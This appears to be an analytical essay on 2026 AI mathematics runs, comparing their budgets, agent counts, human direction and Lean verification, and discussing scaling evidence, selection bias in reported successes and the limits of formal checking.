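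Automated laboratories save time on physical work and can run overnight. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots running experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer treatment, with people still needed to fix them. A full week has 168 hours, about four times as many as an ordinary working week. If a robot could do all 45 weeks of experiments in the earlier example at the same speed, continuous operation would cut them to about 11 weeks. If 30 of those weeks were spent waiting for cells to grow, that time would not shrink, and the total would be about 34 weeks.

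The benefit is therefore greatest when each experiment is short and easy to repeat. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden chose brewer's yeast, whose population can double in about 90 minutes. They added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally designed for drug discovery. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the system can identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the results with little human help. Google's system is still a research prototype, and scientists review its molecular designs, check its plans and watch the robot.

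Robots help much less with questions about slow processes. The oldest mice in the flippase data were 28 months old, so a laboratory repeating the study with newborn mice has to wait that long. A new study of whether prostate cancer returns after treatment has to follow patients for years. Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by using stored samples or data from an earlier study, but only if someone measured the right thing at the time.

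## What time and computing power contributed, and what a long run needs

Any two of the main mathematical runs of 2026 differ in more than one respect, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of extra time or computing power.

| Run | Clock time | Agents | Output tokens | Human input | Verifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta zeros, August | A day and a half, after an earlier session | About 60 | 31 million | Encouragement, requests for more work | Reviews by agents and mathematicians, then Lean | New theorem, but not the intended one |
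| Fermat, August | 11 days | Dozens | 6 billion | Occasional priorities | Lean | Known theorem formalised |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 88 hours | About 10,000 in the successful group | 130 billion | Choice of problems, moving agents, pooling ideas | Lean | Millennium problem solved |
| October results (average) | Undisclosed | Usually one | 1–20 million (outside estimate) | Usually one prompt | Lean for about 42% of papers | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
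| Aaronson–Ambainis, November | First proof on day three | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Problem and scaffold, otherwise undisclosed | Lean | Conjecture proved |
| Fermat, November | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About 2 billion | List of 60 statements, then automatic reminders | Lean | Same theorem formalised again |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Six weeks, continuous share undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Mathematical direction | Lean | Hypothesis proved |

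Clock time is a poor guide to the amount of work in a run. The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,200 times as many output tokens as the zeta run but lasted only 2.4 times as long. It had roughly 170 times as many agents, and each wrote about 25 times as much on average. The August Fermat run lasted three times as long as the Navier–Stokes run but used less than a twentieth of the tokens. The zeta run, despite its length, used only 1.5 to 31 times as many tokens as an average October result.

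### A larger budget

Among the runs with known budgets, the Navier–Stokes run had by far the largest and solved the most famous problem. But laboratories give larger budgets to problems that look harder, so a large budget may reflect how hard the staff expected the problem to be rather than what it required. Nobody has published an attempt to repeat the proof with 1,000 or 100 agents, though nearly 100 were enough for the Euler equations.

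Luck also affects the token count, because a successful run stops when it finds an answer. Two equally hard problems can therefore take very different numbers of tokens.

The successes on smaller budgets are evidence against budget as the main explanation. The agent that found the key idea in the zeta run wrote at most about 3% of the run's tokens, and most of the October results came from one agent. New mathematics did not require a large budget, though Navier–Stokes may have.

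### A better model

A fair comparison of models needs the same scaffold. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran several models in one simple scaffold connected to Lean. On 100 formal statements of research conjectures that people had already settled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 with a limit of under $9 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needed $25. On 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem, and Gemini solved 81 at $113. These costs depend partly on what each company charges, but pricing alone is unlikely to explain a threefold saving with better results.

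The long runs support the same conclusion. OpenAI's First Proof model solved more problems as its training continued. The second Fermat run used a newer model and a third as many tokens as the first, although it also had a head start. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the Navier–Stokes run, so model and budget changed together even within that run.

Brown's slides suggest that capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. If so, a year of progress would be equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in budget, which is larger than the gap between the zeta and Navier–Stokes runs. This forecast is very optimistic if applied to every kind of problem.

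A better model can also make a large budget more useful. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, large budgets let newer models solve harder tasks, so a large budget that doesn't help one model may help its successor.

### Human choice of problem and direction

People can raise the success rate by choosing problems better, without changing the model or the budget. If a mathematician could pick 400 of October's 4,000 problems that included half of the 372 with results, the rate on those 400 would be 46.5% instead of 9%.

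Something similar probably helped in several cases. Specialists had already proved special cases of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and a rumour of success prompted OpenAI to try the Millennium problems. The Riemann proof is the best example of human direction during the work, because Levent Alpöge chose the analogy and the kind of object to look for.

The zeta run is the main counterexample. A non-mathematician chose a problem that was too hard and supplied no mathematics, and Claude still found an important theorem. The October results also needed little human direction after their initial prompts, although OpenAI published at most ten of them.

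People can give a model a standard to meet without suggesting a method. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens looking for weaknesses in cryptography. Its prompts told Claude that the researchers wanted "genuinely hard findings" and not "low hanging fruit". This instruction is more specific than encouragement, but it leaves the whole search to the model.

### A reliable verifier

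Every run in the table used Lean at some stage, but so did many failed attempts. Moalla and colleagues tried 236 statements listed as open, with Lean available for all of them, and settled eight. A verifier makes a large number of attempts usable by checking them, but the model still has to find the proof.

The runs also used Lean differently. In the Fermat runs, it checked each piece as the agents worked. In the Navier–Stokes run, the agents had their proof before GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean. Claude's agents found their theorem about zeta zeros with ordinary reasoning and numerical checks, running 2,400 shell commands, according to Anthropic. In the last two cases, the agents must have recognised a promising argument without a formal check.

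Where Lean does guide the work, results depend on how well the model is connected to it. Moalla and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 undergraduate competition problems. Gemini did worse than Claude in an existing scaffold but better in theirs at the same budget, because it used the tools and stored text more efficiently. A test of two models in a single scaffold can therefore give a misleading ranking.

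### The same model with different budgets

The scaffold that Moalla and colleagues built is useful for testing budgets because it does so little. It works as follows:

1. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean reports errors after every edit.
2. When the model submits the file, or reaches a limit on the number of steps, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
3. If the check fails, a model summarises what it has established, what went wrong and which lemmas might help. The prompt for this step discourages giving up.
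4. The model continues from the current file and the summary until it succeeds or the money runs out.

On the 100 settled conjectures, larger budgets kept producing more solutions.

| Model | Limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Under $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |

Both models solved roughly three more problems each time the budget doubled, so the cost of each extra solution rose quickly. Gemini's first 66 solutions cost at most $38 each, including money spent on failures. The next seven may have cost as much as $600 each.

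Some attempts succeeded only after days. Among the proofs that passed the final check, the longest took 95 active hours, and one attempt went through 1,123 rounds of summarising and continuing. This is good evidence that a model can keep benefiting from more time when Lean checks its work, though a fresh attempt might have been quicker.

The eight open statements came from the same scaffold running GPT-5.6 Sol. Three were conjectures about number sequences, two were about graphs, two were variants of Erdős problems, and one was about whether a certain quantum state exists. They are much less famous than the problems in the first table.

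Other tests with a fixed model also show that extra computing can help well beyond ordinary budgets. McFadyen and colleagues got better results on advanced mathematics with 10 to 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. But they allowed unlimited submissions and sometimes told the model whether an answer was right, so part of the benefit may depend on having a verifier. More computing also improved results for AlphaEvolve, using parallel threads in 2025, and for OpenAI's model on the unit distance conjecture, though each test covered a single problem.

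All of these experiments are much smaller than the largest runs. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price, about 43,000 times the $150 limit in the table above. A curve that rises steadily up to $150 might keep rising up to $6.5 million, or it might flatten at $1,000.

### Long attempts and parallel attempts

Moalla and colleagues also compared the cost of single long attempts and repeated attempts on five open Erdős problems. One long attempt at each problem cost less per success than three separate attempts by the basic agent of AlphaProof Nexus, another Lean system, and could also cost less than repeated runs of their own scaffold. More generally, they found that starting again closed most of the remaining gaps between their results and those of more elaborate systems, but often cost more than continuing. Five problems are too few to establish a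 rule for open mathematics.

A reason for the difference comes from Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*. They divide a proof into discovery, which means finding a workable strategy, and execution, which means turning it into a complete proof. They also divide the budget into equal blocks. If α is the chance of finding a strategy in each block, and ε(*m*) is the chance of completing it within *m* blocks, then an attempt lasting *K* blocks succeeds with probability

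Σ α(1 − α)^(*k*−1) ε(*K* − *k* + 1), summed over *k* from 1 to *K*.

Each term covers the possibility that the model finds its strategy in block *k* and uses the remaining blocks to finish. Suppose α is 1% and execution always takes exactly three blocks. A budget of eight blocks then gives these chances:

| How the budget is divided | Latest block for finding a strategy | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
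| One attempt of eight blocks | Sixth | 5.9% |
| Two attempts of four blocks | Second | 3.9% |
| Eight attempts of one block | None | 0% |

If execution took only one block, all three divisions would give the same 7.7%, so the advantage of a long attempt depends on how much work remains after the main idea.

Hasan and colleagues tested this on 57 olympiad problems with blocks of 200,000 output tokens. To measure execution, they gave models a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then finished 162 of 171 attempts within one block, so longer runs helped it mainly by giving it more chances to find a strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more than GPT-5.5 from extra time to finish. An AI model graded the proofs, and a panel of former olympiad medallists agreed with it on 48 of the 50 proofs they checked.

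Two of the November proofs seem to have been slow to work out after the key idea was in place. PSI's system suggested its central inequality early and completed the proof on the third day. Alpöge and Claude settled on their sum over the primes on 20 October and had a proof nearly four weeks later. In the zeta run, by contrast, an agent wrote out the main argument a little over two hours after receiving its task.

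Agents can also share work in parallel. *GitSwarm* (2026) describes a system in which many workers add to a common repository. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 23.3 correct proofs with a budget of 20 workers to 29 with 160, though it dipped at 80. A single agent that kept going solved 26.5 with a similar amount of input. With GPT-5.5, separate attempts reached a perfect score with fewer tokens than the shared system, if a perfect verifier picked the right answers. Sharing also adds overhead, because workers read more as the repository grows.

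### Selection in what laboratories report

A laboratory that tries 50 famous problems, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of solving at least one. If it announces only its successes, the system looks impressive and readers cannot estimate the 5% success rate. Even a success on the first attempt gives little information, because it could come from a system with a 90% success rate or a lucky one with a 10% rate.

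Selection can also happen within a single problem. OpenAI said it picked the best of a few attempts for some of its First Proof answers. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts produce at least one correct answer 66% of the time.

Some failures are public, including Claude's first session on the Riemann hypothesis and the early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem. According to thezvi, when OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Brown also acknowledged failures on other major problems but said OpenAI had not spent much on each. Those failures are therefore weak evidence against longer runs.

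The most reliable success rates come from lists of problems fixed in advance. OpenAI reported results on 9% of its October problems, and Moalla and colleagues settled 3.4% of theirs. The lists and models were different, so these rates don't show which system is better. But either rate is a better starting point for judging the chance of solving an ordinary open problem than the record of announced successes.

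Selection bias also weakens any lesson drawn from the first table. Most of those runs kept partial results and used Lean, but unpublished failed runs may have done the same. The requirements below rest partly on logic and partly on past cases, and the lessons from cases would be more secure if laboratories published comparable failures.

### A possible answer and a trustworthy check

A very expensive run first needs a model with some chance of success. The small Pythia models, whose chance was close to zero, solved no programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds one time in a million. An even chance of at least one success would then cost about $700 million. If the next model succeeds one time in 10,000, the cost falls to about $7 million, so waiting is probably the better investment.

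Nobody knows this chance beforehand, but an easier problem can help in estimating it. OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only after a small group had solved the Euler problem. The zeta run partly counts against this requirement, since it produced a theorem even though it was unlikely to reach its goal. A laboratory can reasonably use 31 million tokens in the hope of a useful unplanned result, but it would need a better reason to use 130 billion.

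The run also needs a verifier that the model can't fool. Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect proofs in the year after the announcement of a prize in 1908, as Anthropic notes, and agents could produce that many in an afternoon. People can do the checking instead of a computer when there is one proof to read, as mathematicians did for the unit distance conjecture, but they can't do this for the first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean that people have ever written.

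Even a proof that Lean accepts can mislead a user who doesn't check the formal statement. The system of Moalla and colleagues "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier, because the formal statement lacked a necessary condition. The model had correctly refuted the statement as written. The researchers found several such mistakes, most of which the maintainers of the collection have since fixed. If the conjecture had still been open, someone who checked only that Lean accepted the proof could have announced a false result.

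Bugs in Lean itself are a smaller risk, because independent checkers offer some protection. Trail of Bits reports that a bug that allowed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Partial results, varied approaches and when to stop

Agents on a long run have to save what they learn, because no model can keep days of work in its context window. The Fermat project is the best example, since it succeeded only after the team gave agents a shared graph of statements. Failed attempts still contributed about 7% of the lines in the final proof, not counting standard generated code. Agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform and used all but about 800 of them.

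That efficiency depended on having a known proof to follow. In the zeta run, most of the stored results were explanations of why an approach failed. They were still useful, because the successful agent began by reading three earlier agents' files.

The storage system can be simple. Moalla and colleagues kept only a working file and a summary, with no graph. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash on 672 undergraduate competition problems, they solved 598 at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which does build a graph, solved 597 at $1.47 each with the same model. This comparison is evidence against prescribing a detailed plan, but not against saving results. Many of the October results suggest that short runs may need no separate storage.

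Varied approaches matter because thousands of agents with the same wrong idea are no better than one. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches and only one works. If 10,000 agents all follow one approach chosen at random, they have at most a 10% chance of solving the problem. If they split evenly among the ten, 1,000 of them will be working on the right one. Splitting them is better if 1,000 agents are enough to finish the proof, but useless if it needs all 10,000.

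OpenAI dealt with this by having groups explore separately at first and then share their best ideas. Claude's record of the zeta run likewise lists approaches from many parts of number theory, most of them marked as dead ends. The Riemann proof is a partial counterexample. Alpöge pursued a fairly specific plan with Claude for six weeks, and they didn't need a wide search because they had a good enough sense of direction.

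A person or a program must also decide when to move resources. OpenAI's staff made this decision after the Euler proof. Hasan and colleagues tested an automatic rule for the smaller decision of whether to continue an unfinished attempt or start again. The rule used each model's measured rates of discovery and execution, and it did modestly better than always choosing the same option. Those rates can't be measured on an open problem, because the measurement requires giving the model a correct strategy and nobody has one.

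A strict rule could also stop a run too soon. Claude judged further work on the Riemann hypothesis unpromising shortly before it found the theorem about zeta zeros, so an automatic rule based on its opinion would have ended the session. Increasing the budget in small steps, and reviewing the saved results after each one, would limit the harm from stopping too early or continuing too long. Developers now monitor such runs and isolate them from outside systems, which also makes them easier to stop.

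### People who can use the answer

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra to assemble one basic claim from statements scattered throughout the paper. The day after the release, hardly anyone appeared to have understood any of the new proofs.

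A theorem can be useful even if nobody understands it. Other results can cite it, and Axiom Math extended the Riemann argument nine days after its announcement. But people have to know that a result exists and what it implies before they can decide what to do with it. In biology they also need a laboratory, because a long run on existing data may produce only a good hypothesis to test.

### Whether this is brute force

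Even a run with 10,000 agents cannot literally try everything until something works. If a text of 1,000 tokens had only two reasonable choices for each token, there would be 2^1,000 possible texts, or about 10^301. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote enough tokens for only 130 million texts of that length, and their proof was much longer, at 165 pages. The model therefore had to rule out almost every possibility without examining it.

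The search through about 10^19 elliptic curves came much closer to brute force, although even that search covered only promising families. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is very different. Turturean reports that its first expert readers told PSI it combines several lines of research "in a rather magical way".

The objection is fairer if it means that most of the work fails. Claude had 650 unsuccessful ideas, and the 10,000 agents presumably discarded far more. Human mathematicians also fail often, but their failures are spread over many people and years, and most go unpublished. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether the final proof is correct.

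In the slides, Brown defends large-scale computing with a passage from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which Richard Sutton argues that search and learning have been the most successful general methods in AI because they improve with more computation. Moalla and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since their simple loop often matched systems with more human design. But they also found that a poor connection to Lean could waste much of a budget, so good engineering was still necessary.
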